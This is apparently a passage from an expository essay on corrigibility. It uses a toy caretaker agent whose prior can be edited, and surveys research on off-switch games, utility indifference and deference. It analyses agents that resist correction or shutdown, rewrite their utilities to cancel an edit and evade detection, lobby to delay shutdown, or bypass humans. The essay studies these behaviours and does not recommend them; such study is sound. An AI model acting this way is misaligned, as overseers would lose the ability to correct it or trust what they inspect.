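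An edit matters much less if the agent can learn. Suppose a signal arrives every evening, and with probability 0.8 it indicates the colour that feels. Otherwise it indicates the other colour. Each red signal multiplies the odds on red by 4 and each blue signal divides them by 4, so only the number of red signals minus the number of blue signals matters. The caretaker powers red when its odds on red are above 4:5, or 0.8.

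| Red's lead in signals | Odds on red, prior 0.6 | Choice | Odds on red, prior 0.3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.375 | Blue | 0.11 | Blue |
| 0 | 1.5 | Red | 0.43 | Blue |
| +1 | 6 | Red | 1.71 | Red |

The original and edited caretakers disagree only when the signals are tied. They are tied on the first day, when there are none. After that, a tie can happen only after an even number of signals, 2k, and its probability is the number of ways to choose k signals out of 2k, multiplied by (0.8 × 0.2)ᵏ. Adding these up for every k gives the expected number of tied days:

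1/√(1 − 4 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 1/√(1 − 0.64) ≈ 1.67

A tie is equally likely whichever devices feel, so on days with a tie the original caretaker's probability is still 0.6 and the wrong choice still loses 2.8. The total expected loss is 2.8 × 1.67, or about 4.67, even if the caretaker runs forever and doesn't discount. An agent has little reason to defend its prior if it will soon learn the truth, but if it never can, that reason grows with every day it expects to run.

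### Small edits

The edit to 0.5 did no harm because the caretaker faces the same decision every day, with a threshold at 4/9. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) works out how an agent should value a probability when it doesn't know which decisions it will face. Alice takes an umbrella if she thinks the chance of rain is above 2/5. She expects to lose nothing by acting on someone else's probability, with her own utilities, as long as it is on the same side of 2/5 as hers. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1, she expects to do worse with any probability other than her own.

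The caretaker's case becomes similar if the threshold varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the losses from the two possible mistakes always add up to 18, as the 10 and the 8 do now. An edit from x to y then causes a wrong choice whenever the threshold falls between x and y, and the loss from that choice is 18 times the distance from x to the threshold. The average loss is 9(x − y)² a day, which is 0.09 for an edit from 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.81 for an edit from 0.6 to 0.3.

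Because the loss from an edit depends on the square of the distance, a series of small edits looks less harmful than one large one. Going from 0.6 to 0.3 in three equal steps loses 0.09 per step, or 0.27 in total, if the caretaker judges each step by the prior it has at that point. With the original fixed threshold, the difference is even larger. An edit from 0.6 to 0.45 causes no loss. At 0.45 the caretaker values powering red at 4.5 and powering blue at 4.4, so it would give up only 0.1 a day to prevent a further edit to 0.3. A caretaker that judged edits one at a time would therefore barely resist, but one that foresaw the second edit would object to the first, because it would know that its successor would do little to prevent the second.

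### Priors that approve of themselves

The same inequality applies to the new prior. Once its prior has been changed to 0.3, the caretaker values powering blue at 5.6 and powering red at 3, and would give up as much as 2.6 a day to stop anyone from restoring the prior to 0.6. So an installer who makes a mistake may find it hard to undo.

In Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes properties of an AI that the AI wants to keep as they are, whatever their current setting. Utility functions are the standard example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill people and he doesn't want that now. Yudkowsky adds that priors are also consistent under reflection by default, since a Bayesian agent wants its copies to have the same prior, or that prior updated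 on evidence.

Such settings don't correct themselves as an AI improves. A self-improving AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct the mistake without special help, because the mistake hinders its understanding of the world. It has no similar reason to replace its prior. This matters less for ordinary questions, because evidence soon makes up for most differences between priors, as it did with the nightly signals. Yudkowsky is more worried about priors that let tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate an agent's decisions. Evidence can't make up for different priors over observationally equivalent hypotheses, so his claim applies to them without qualification.

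A commenter on Arbital agreed that these settings won't fix themselves, but suggested building a system that defers to human judgment and so might adopt the prior that people would endorse. Someone replied that this could just move the problem into the system's model of the people.

### A theorem about self-modification

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self shares them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a formal version of this claim and shows that the result depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

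In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the policy or the utility function that it will have at the next step. It can make any such change at any time, and it knows what the change will lead to. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. Neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on the changes it has made to itself. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

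| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Wants a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

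In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent uses the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because it predicts that a successor satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, in all the situations it actually reaches. The proof is similar to the derivation above. A successor that chose badly after some observation would lower the agent's expected utility, so an agent that chooses optimally won't pick it. The theorem still allows changes that don't affect how well the agent does, such as the caretaker's edit to 0.5.

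The theorem doesn't cover prior edits directly, because the model holds the agent's beliefs fixed. The agent can choose a new policy or a new utility function, but not a new prior. To cover prior edits, we can replace the edited prior with the policy it would lead to, π_Q. The agent could adopt π_Q, and it judges that policy by its unedited beliefs, as in the inequality.

When the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, there is also a shorter argument. Utility in this model depends only on actions and observations, so it cannot specify that power is worth 10 if red feels. The model can include only the caretaker's effective utility, scaled down to fit between 0 and 1, which already contains the prior. Editing the prior therefore counts as changing the utility function, and the theorem applies unchanged.

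The theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues leave out changes made by other people, but still conclude that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The inequality partly supports this conclusion. The caretaker has a reason to resist an edit to 0.3 only if it can do so while giving up less than 2.8 a day. Otherwise, the edit goes through.

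### Agents that don't judge by present beliefs

The first exceptions to the inequality are agents that evaluate the future in some other way. For example, a caretaker could judge each future day by the prior it will have on that day, just as the hedonistic agent judges it by the utilities it will have then. With a prior of p on red, the caretaker expects 10p or 8(1 − p), whichever is larger.

This caretaker expects 6 a day with a prior of 0.6 and 5 a day with a prior of 0.5, so it would give up 1 a day to prevent an edit that wouldn't change anything it does. It would welcome an edit to 0.2, which raises its expectation to 6.4 and makes it switch to blue. If it could edit itself, it would become certain that red feels and expect 10 a day. This wishful thinking doesn't make the caretaker easy to correct, because an installer who changed its prior to 0.2 might come back the next day to find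 it at 1.

A caretaker like the ignorant agent assumes that it will go on powering red whatever anyone does to its prior. It expects 6 a day with or without the edit, so it doesn't resist. That may be convenient for people who want to correct the agent, but an agent that sees no harm in changes to itself may also wreck its own software or hardware by accident, which Everitt and colleagues treat as the main risk with ignorant agents.

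### Edits that come with payment

The inequality compares two policies in the same circumstances. If the installer also changes the circumstances, an agent that judges by its present beliefs may accept the edit.

Suppose the installer offers the caretaker a larger daily supply of power in return for accepting an edit of its prior to 0.3, and the benefit to a device is proportional to the power it gets. The edited caretaker would send all the power to blue, which is worth 3.2 per unit by the present prior. To match the 6 that the caretaker expects now, the supply would have to rise from 1 unit to 6/3.2, or 1.875 units. The increase has to be this large because the edited caretaker would send the power to the colour that the present caretaker considers wrong.

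An agent might also gain from changing its prior if other agents can inspect it and prefer to deal with those who share their own. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) similarly note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be readier to make deals with it. Levinstein's analysis excludes cases like this by assuming that an agent's beliefs don't affect the facts it has beliefs about, and that the agent doesn't value beliefs for their own sake.

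### An editor who might know better

People often let someone else's judgment replace their own, for instance when they leave an investment decision to an adviser. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference as preferring to give the other person "power of attorney", so that decisions follow their probabilities and your utilities. The paper proves that you would want this for every possible decision if and only if you totally trust the other person. Total trust means that, for any quantity, if you learned that their estimate was at least t, your own estimate would be at least t.

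You don't have to know the expert's probabilities in advance. In one of their examples, you think two possibilities are equally likely, and you expect the expert to give the first a probability of 0.9 if it is true and the second 0.8 if it is true. You would rather let the expert decide, even though you can't predict the decision.

For the caretaker, this means an edit whose result it can't predict. Say it thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the installer will write a number above 4/9 if red feels, and a 0.2 chance if blue feels. Accepting whatever the installer writes is then worth

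0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 8 = 7.36

a day, compared with 6 for refusing, so the caretaker would pay up to 1.36 a day to have the edit.

But in that case the installer's number is evidence, so the hypotheses aren't observationally equivalent. If they are equivalent, the installer has the same probability h of writing a high number whichever hypothesis is true. Accepting the edit is then worth 6h + 3.2(1 − h), which is never more than 6. So an ideal agent can't trust an editor on questions where only an edit could change its mind.

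A less than ideal agent might accept a new prior because it thinks the installer has reasoned more carefully about what feelings depend on. But it would already need to believe that careful reasoning on this subject tends to lead to the truth, and it could not have learned that from any observation.

Dorst and colleagues also show that someone can exploit an agent whose beliefs change in a way it didn't value beforehand. Suppose the schedule for tomorrow says blue. The caretaker, with a prior of 0.6, gives up something worth 2.7 to have it changed to red. Overnight the installer edits the prior to 0.3, and in the morning the caretaker gives up something worth 2.5 to have the schedule changed back. It has now given up 5.2 in total and has the same schedule it started with. A caretaker that foresaw this would instead use the 2.7 to prevent the edit.

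### Where the prior came from

So far the caretaker has taken its prior for granted. The economist Robin Hanson thinks a rational agent can't do that. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he considers someone who firmly believes that fleas sing, then learns that experimenters put the belief there by altering people's brains. Keeping the belief seems irrational, even though the person has learned nothing new about fleas.

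To make this precise, Hanson imagines each agent at an earlier stage, when it is uncertain both about the world and about which priors nature will give to whom. Its beliefs at that stage are its pre-prior, q. An agent i is pre-rational if, for every event E,

q(E | the agents receive priors p₁, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)

An agent's prior must be what it would get by updating the pre-prior on who received which prior. So if an event E is just as likely in situations where the agent would have received a different prior, the two priors must give E the same probability.

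Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To be pre-rational, each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only where a smaller universe was more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior is connected to the size of the universe only through its connection with their own. If the difference between them comes from ordinary genetic inheritance, neither can reasonably believe this, because genes don't vary with the size of the universe.

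Suppose the caretaker learns that its installer chose between 0.6 and 0.4 by tossing a coin. The toss has nothing to do with which devices feel, so a pre-rational caretaker would have ended up with the same probability either way. This caretaker isn't pre-rational, but by its own standards it has no reason to change that. The coin toss is equally likely whichever devices feel, so the odds stay at 3:2, and switching to blue still means an expected loss of 2.8 a day.

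Demski discusses a similar robot, invented by Dai, in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. The robot's programmer tosses a coin to decide whether it will expect other coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, although it breaks no law of probability and the robot has no motive to change. But neither Demski nor Dai can find anything in Hanson's paper about how the robot should become pre-rational. The caretaker would have the same difficulty. It could satisfy the condition by always adopting 0.5 or by always adopting 0.3, whatever the coin showed, and these lead to different colours. Hanson replied in the comments that a complete method for becoming rational is too much to ask for at once, and that the paper was meant to add one constraint. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't help the caretaker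 decide where to send the power.

Pre-rationality could make an agent less attached to its prior without making it any readier to accept someone else's. Hanson's argument gives the caretaker a reason to doubt its 0.6, but the caretaker would also have to consider where the edited prior came from. Hanson later wrote, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, that if someone had just used a brain probe to change your prior at random, you would probably want to reverse the change. Demski imagines a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays, and suggests that its designers could have it repair itself whenever it finds signs of a hit. Such a robot might well treat an installer's edit as another hit unless it thought the installer's choice of number had some connection with the truth, and it can't think that about the caretaker's question.

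The argument also depends on treating the prior as a belief. Demski finds it reasonable for two people to average their beliefs if they discover that the beliefs differ only because of genetic chance, but doesn't find it as reasonable to average their values. If a prior instead measures how much an agent cares about each possible world, as Dai reads it, the caretaker could admit its 0.6 came from a coin toss and keep it anyway, as people keep tastes they acquired by accident.

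### Agents that never update

Some decision theorists think that an ideal agent would hold its prior even more firmly than the caretaker does. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose the best policy for every situation it might meet, then follows that policy without reevaluating it based on what it learns.

In the standard example, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. After seeing tails, an ordinary agent refuses to pay because it now has nothing to gain, while an updateless agent still pays.

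Demski asks what happens if Omega comes back every week and makes the same offer based on the same toss. An updateless agent pays $100 every week forever. Now suppose someone edits its prior on heads from 0.5 to below 1/101, the point where paying stops being worthwhile. By its original prior, the edit costs $4,950 a week if Omega's predictions take the edit into account. That is still true years after the agent saw the coin land tails. An ordinary agent would have stopped caring about its prior on that coin once it saw the result. So an updateless agent can have the caretaker's reason to defend its prior even on questions that evidence has settled.

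Demski thinks this goes too far, and that by the hundredth week the agent is wasting money on a world that never existed. An agent also needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will include some odd worlds. One might contain lizards who reward agents for what they would do on Earth, and a strictly updateless agent could go on trying to please the lizards whatever it saw. Demski would prefer agents that eventually act on what they have learned. People who choose a prior for an AI are also unsure which prior they really endorse, and they would want the AI to use what it learns about that.

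Critics reply that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe, and that in any single decision an agent must either ignore the evidence or give up the advantage of ignoring it. Demski accepts this tradeoff for single decisions, but thinks that over a long series of them an agent can keep some of the advantage and still learn. No one has yet worked out a prior that is broad enough to learn from and reliably produces this behaviour.

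In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggest a more limited kind of openness. Their agent revises its prior only when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. It then works out what prior it should have had at the start, and switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior, given what it has already done.

A game of Chicken illustrates this. Alice faces a driver who can predict what she will do. She plans never to swerve, expecting the driver to foresee this and swerve first. Instead the driver comes straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that the driver might be crazy and never swerve. Refusing to swerve now has an expected loss of 10 times the probability that the driver is crazy, while a policy of swerving has a loss of 1. If her new prior puts that probability above 0.1, she swerves. A sane driver who knows this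 can drive straight at her to make her consider that the driver might be crazy.

Macé and colleagues accept this weakness because they think following a policy that ignores a real possibility is worse. They add that an open-minded agent might still want to lock in its policy, for example if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now. Such an agent has much the same reason to prevent its own revisions as the caretaker has to prevent the installer's revisions.

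Being open to new hypotheses may not change the caretaker's odds much. One popular rule for adding a hypothesis keeps the ratios between the old ones constant. If the caretaker had never considered that neither colour might feel, and now gives that a probability of 0.5, red falls to 0.3 and blue to 0.2, and the odds between them are still 3:2. Macé and colleagues mention philosophers who reject this as a general rule, because a new possibility can affect how the old ones compare. A new theory of what feelings depend on might have that effect. The caretaker would then revise its odds without any observation that favoured one colour, but it would be following its own principles for setting priors, and those might not lead to the number the installer wants.

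### Cancelling an edit

Suppose an ordinary caretaker learns that the installer is going to change its prior to 0.3 tonight. It can't prevent this, but it can rewrite its own utility function first. Using the rescaling that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane stressed, it changes the utility of 10 to 20 and the utility of 8 to about 4.57. After both changes, the two options still have expected utilities of 6 and 3.2, so the caretaker keeps powering red.

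By its original prior and utilities, the caretaker loses nothing from this rewriting and avoids losing 2.8 a day in expected utility. But it has to do the rewriting before the edit. Afterwards, with a prior of 0.3 and the old values of 10 and 8, it would think powering blue was right and would not want to go back.

The caretaker could protect itself against every future edit by becoming the simple machine that just values powering red at 6 and powering blue at 3.2. This works even against an edit to exactly 0, which rescaling can't cancel because that would require dividing by zero. But the simple machine would ignore evidence about feelings, so a caretaker that thought a test might become possible would do better to rescale.

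An agent has reason to preserve its prior and utility function as a pair, because its choices depend on the two together. Researchers usually describe goal stability as keeping the same utility function, but someone who checked only the utilities would find no change in a caretaker whose prior had gone from 0.6 to 0.3, even though it had switched to blue for good. They would also raise a false alarm about the caretaker that had replaced utilities of 10 and 8 with 20 and 4.57 and was still powering red. An installer who wants a prior edit to last therefore also has to stop the caretaker from rewriting its utilities, or else make the edit without warning.

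## Formal games of correction: would the agent let its prior be changed?

The caretaker would give up as much as 2.8 a day to stop an installer from changing its prior from 0.6 to 0.3. The installer could try to overpower or outwit it, but AI safety researchers would rather build agents that have no reason to resist. They have proposed formal conditions for such agents and several designs that aim to meet them. Nearly all of this work is about switching an agent off or changing its utility function, so it needs some adapting to apply to a prior.

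### Conditions for accepting an edit

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down, and they want to combine the two so that the agent meets five conditions. Each condition has a counterpart for a prior edit:

| Shutdown | Prior edit |
|---|---|
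| The agent shuts down if someone presses the button | The agent acts on the new prior after an edit |
| It has no incentive to prevent the press | It has no incentive to prevent the edit |
| It has no incentive to cause the press | It has no incentive to cause the edit |
| It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too | It builds other agents only if they accept edits too |
| Otherwise it maximises its normal utility function | Otherwise it acts on its present prior and utilities |

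The first condition has to require the caretaker to make the choices that follow from the new prior and its original utilities of 10 and 8. Requiring it only to store the new prior isn't enough, because a caretaker that changes its utilities to 20 and 4.57 before the edit will store 0.3 and keep powering red.

Soares and colleagues also want a corrigible agent to avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Honesty is especially important when changing an agent's prior, because an installer who can't read the caretaker's program has to ask the caretaker what its prior is.

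The simplest proposal is to penalise the caretaker for locking the installer out. Soares and colleagues reject such penalties, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They argue that an agent that still has a reason to avoid correction will search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. The caretaker could, for example, rewrite its utilities instead of locking the installer out.

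### Waiting for someone who knows more

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

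A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U isn't negative. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks that U might be positive or negative. The advantage over the next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

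E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

The caretaker can propose powering red, with blue getting the power if the installer refuses. Compared with powering blue, powering red is worth 10 a day if red feels and −8 if blue feels, and the caretaker gives these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An installer who knew which devices feel would allow the proposal only if red feels, so waiting for the installer's decision would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 a day. Powering red at once would be worth 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 a day less, so the caretaker would prefer to let the installer decide.

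But the installer doesn't know which devices feel, so their choice has no connection with the truth and the caretaker can't gain by leaving the decision to them. An installer who gives red a probability of 0.4 will always refuse, so waiting loses 2.8 a day, the same as an edit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise find that the robot has no reason to wait for the human when they replace the human's choice with a random event.

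They also give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. The caretaker thinks the installer knows no more than a toddler about which devices feel.

The exception is a robot that expects the same utility from acting and from switching off. It loses nothing by waiting, however poor the human's judgment. A caretaker with a prior of 4/9, where red and blue tie, is in this position. Designers who weren't sure which prior they wanted could start it at 4/9. It would have no reason to resist or help with its first edit, but after an edit to 0.3 it would resist being changed back.

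Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to make an agent accept correction. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect human overrides to correct any mistakes, so it expects them only to make it less successful. Even if the agent sincerely cares about human welfare, it has an incentive to make overrides less likely, since it can often do this without harming anyone. Clark argues that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational. The caretaker is uncertain about which devices feel, but it doesn't expect the installer's intervention to correct it on that question, so it still expects an override to make it less successful.

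### Doing what the human wants

The robot in the off-switch game maximises the human's utility, not its own. If the caretaker had this goal, the installer's prior might matter, but only on one reading of what the installer wants.

The installer wants power to go to the devices that feel. A caretaker that tries to make this happen will judge its options by its own prior, and will power red even though the installer would choose blue. A caretaker that tries to do what the installer would choose, given the installer's beliefs, will use the installer's probability of 0.4 and power blue.

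On the second reading, the caretaker again has a reason to wait. The installer's decision still carries no information about which devices feel, but it is good evidence of what the installer wants. Nobody needs to edit the caretaker's 0.6, because that number no longer affects where the power goes. The caretaker would have to learn the installer's prior and would copy any mistake in it, and no evidence would expose the mistake.

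The formal game doesn't distinguish between these readings, because the human in it already knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that theorists usually model the robot's uncertainty by assuming that Nature draws the utility from a probability distribution both players know. In the caretaker's case, neither player knows the utility, and they disagree about the probabilities.

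### A wrong prior as a programming error

Even when the human does know more, the robot may have been programmed wrongly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tests whether a robot with such a mistake still defers to the human. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's goals from the human's behaviour.

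In Carey's first game, a system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so the system calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty system always takes the risky option, whatever the human recommends, because it calculates that option's value as at least 2. In half of these cases, or 5% overall, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. These losses lower the game's expected value by 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

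An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because a faulty system expects to gain by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey, the human can order the safe option and then a shutdown. This plan is worth 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth 0.9 on average. But if the system can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works, a faulty one will take it, and the expected value is negative again.

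The theorem about waiting doesn't apply here because it assumes the robot has correct beliefs about what the human values. Carey notes that "with trivial modification" a wrong prior would cause the same problems.

If a programmer typed a prior of 0.6 instead of 0.4, evidence would soon outweigh the mistake on most questions, but on a question that no evidence can settle, it would last as long as a sign error in the reward function.

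It would also be hard to detect. Carey discusses a safeguard in which a system obeys the human for a fixed period, then acts on its own judgment only if it has predicted the human's instructions well. A system that can't tell a better action from a worse one could pass this test by predicting that the human will always choose "the action", and then choose the worse one every time. A caretaker with a mistyped prior could also pass, since caretakers with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 make the same predictions about everything they will observe.

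Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately verified module that works even if the programmers made mistakes in the rest of the system. To change a prior, the module might overwrite the stored number. It would also have to restore the original utilities, in case the caretaker had rewritten them to cancel the edit. The caretaker would still have a reason to disable the module.

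### When there is nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then act. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this the main objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty about its goal. An AI may defer to people because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But it could do better by avoiding shutdown, learning what they know and pursuing the goal itself. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now.

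Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. People can correct its guess about the colour while it is unsure, but they can't persuade it not to make paperclips, because it was never uncertain about that goal.

A commenter on the Arbital essay points out that people who shut an AI down would probably build a better one, so an uncertain AI might find shutdown more attractive than the essay assumes. This doesn't make shutdown more attractive to the caretaker, which would expect a replacement with the installer's prior to be worse by 2.8 a day.

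The essay also considers uncertainty that no observation could resolve. It concludes that the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a fixed utility function, with no incentive to defer. By default, it would also resist attempts to change how it forms beliefs about its goal. The caretaker is in exactly this situation, and the averaged function is its effective utility. Other agents stop deferring after they have learned all they can, but the caretaker has no incentive to defer on this question from the start because it has nothing to learn.

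If the right goal is among the possibilities the AI considers and evidence can identify it, the AI can stop deferring with little harm once it has learned enough. But the caretaker can stop deferring only with its prior still at 0.6, whether or not that is a good number.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when both sides know things that the other doesn't. In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

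| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should approve only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The expected payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. An assistant that shares the human's goals may therefore bypass the human, even one who is perfectly rational.

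Giving the human more information can make the assistant more likely to act without asking. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the best expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant can achieve it only by running one of its two types of code without asking.

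Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant always waits in some optimal plan if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, and never waits in some optimal plan if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows. Neither the caretaker nor the installer can observe anything relevant to which devices feel, so both results apply, and it makes no difference who decides.

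Both players in this model start with the same prior, so they can't disagree, and the result seems wrong for two parties who do. If the installer's prior were also 0.6, the installer would power red too and wouldn't want an edit. Garber and colleagues leave games between players with different priors to future work.

### Compensating the agent

Designers might instead accept that an edit looks like a loss to the caretaker and compensate the caretaker for it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a switch that changes an AI from one utility function to another. The AI should want to keep the switch working but should not want to cause or prevent its use. An edit to the prior fits this description if it is expressed as a change in effective utility.

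Soares and colleagues add a compensation term to the agent's utility in every case where someone presses the button:

compensation = expected utility without the press − expected utility with the press

For the caretaker, this is the 2.8 a day it expects to lose from the edit. The compensation is a number added to the caretaker's utility, not an extra supply of power. It doesn't affect what the caretaker does after the edit because it is the same whichever colour gets the power.

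To set this number, the installer has to know how the caretaker will respond to the edit. A caretaker with a prior of 0.4 and values of 15 and 5.33 would keep powering red if someone changed its prior to 0.3. Red would still be worth 4.5 to it and blue only 3.7, so it expects to lose nothing from the edit. If the installer gave it 2.8 a day anyway, it would have a reason to get itself edited, which breaks the third condition.

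The right amount of compensation usually changes with new information. But no evidence will change the caretaker's probability of 0.6, so its compensation needs adjusting only when something else changes, such as the supply of power.

The first of two remaining problems is that the agent won't sacrifice anything to keep its successors correctable. Suppose the caretaker builds a helper to distribute the power, and would lose 0.01 a day by making the helper accept edits. The caretaker won't accept this loss, because the compensation makes up for whatever goes wrong if an edit arrives and the helper ignores it. Soares and colleagues prove that this kind of agent prefers even a tiny gain in normal operation to any improvement in how well it responds to correction.

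The second problem is that the agent may try to "manage the news". In their example, an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 without a press, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm. The caretaker will never get bad news about which devices feel, but it might learn that the power supply has failed. It would have a similar reason to arrange for edits to arrive on days when that happens. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened without the press might fix this, but they consider the problem with successors harder.

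Carey finds indifference brittle for another reason. In one version, a system that has reached the place where its switch works gets as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. If avoiding that place would slightly reduce the system's reward, it goes there and lets the human shut it down. If avoiding it would slightly increase the reward, for instance because the system can use the switch's parts for something else, it stays away, and the human can no longer expect a positive result. Keeping the system exactly indifferent would leave its choice undefined. Designers could let the human break every tie, but the system would then have no independence whenever it could be shut down.

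Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses simulations to show how exact the balance has to be. The simulated agent runs a factory that can make ten cars per time step. It gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People eventually press a button to stop petrol production, after which the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car it makes. The agent can make nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. It lobbied for a later press at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried.

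Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press, trying seven values from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied to delay the press when the reward was below 2, lobbied to bring it forward when the reward was above 2, and left people alone at 2. The caretaker is indifferent to the edit when its compensation is 2.8 a day. It would give up as much as 0.1 a day to prevent the edit if the compensation were 2.7, or to bring it about if the compensation were 2.9.

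In Holtman's solution, which builds on an idea of Armstrong's, the agent calculates the balancing amount itself when someone presses the button. This would also spare the installer from working out the caretaker's prior. Holtman proves that agents built this way meet all five conditions in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, and that they have a reason to protect the key parts of the mechanism. But in the paper's second version, Holtman mentions a case where an agent meets all the conditions and is still less corrigible than people would like.

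The proof covers changes to an agent's utility function, not to its beliefs. Holtman's simulated agent predicts the future by running an exact copy of its universe, so it has no uncertain beliefs to edit. The proof applies to the caretaker's edit only if someone first rewrites the edit as a change in effective utility, which is possible because the hypotheses predict the same observations.

### Ranking obedience above the task

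*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the agent's goals instead of balancing them. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five conditions in every environment where an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its rewards, and earn rewards in states that people consider catastrophic. The proposed agent therefore has five separate utilities, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference.

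The utility for deference is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches off on its own. Unlike the robot in the original game, this agent doesn't need to believe that the human knows anything in order to defer. Nayebi proves that in one round of the partially observable off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch working. Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the five utilities with small errors.

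A caretaker built this way would ask the installer each day and power blue when told to, even though it expected to lose 2.8. But its prior would still be 0.6, and it would go back to red if the installer stopped giving instructions. The game has no move for accepting a new prior, so designers would have to add one. They could treat "keep my present prior" as an action that needs the installer's approval, and the proof that the agent waits should then apply.

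Other parts of the design rely on the agent's beliefs, because the agent uses its own probabilities to judge whether an action would disable the off switch and whether the action would be hard to undo. An agent wrongly certain that a wire had nothing to do with the switch could cut the wire without penalty. Editing the caretaker's beliefs about wiring might therefore cause this problem, though editing its prior about feelings wouldn't.

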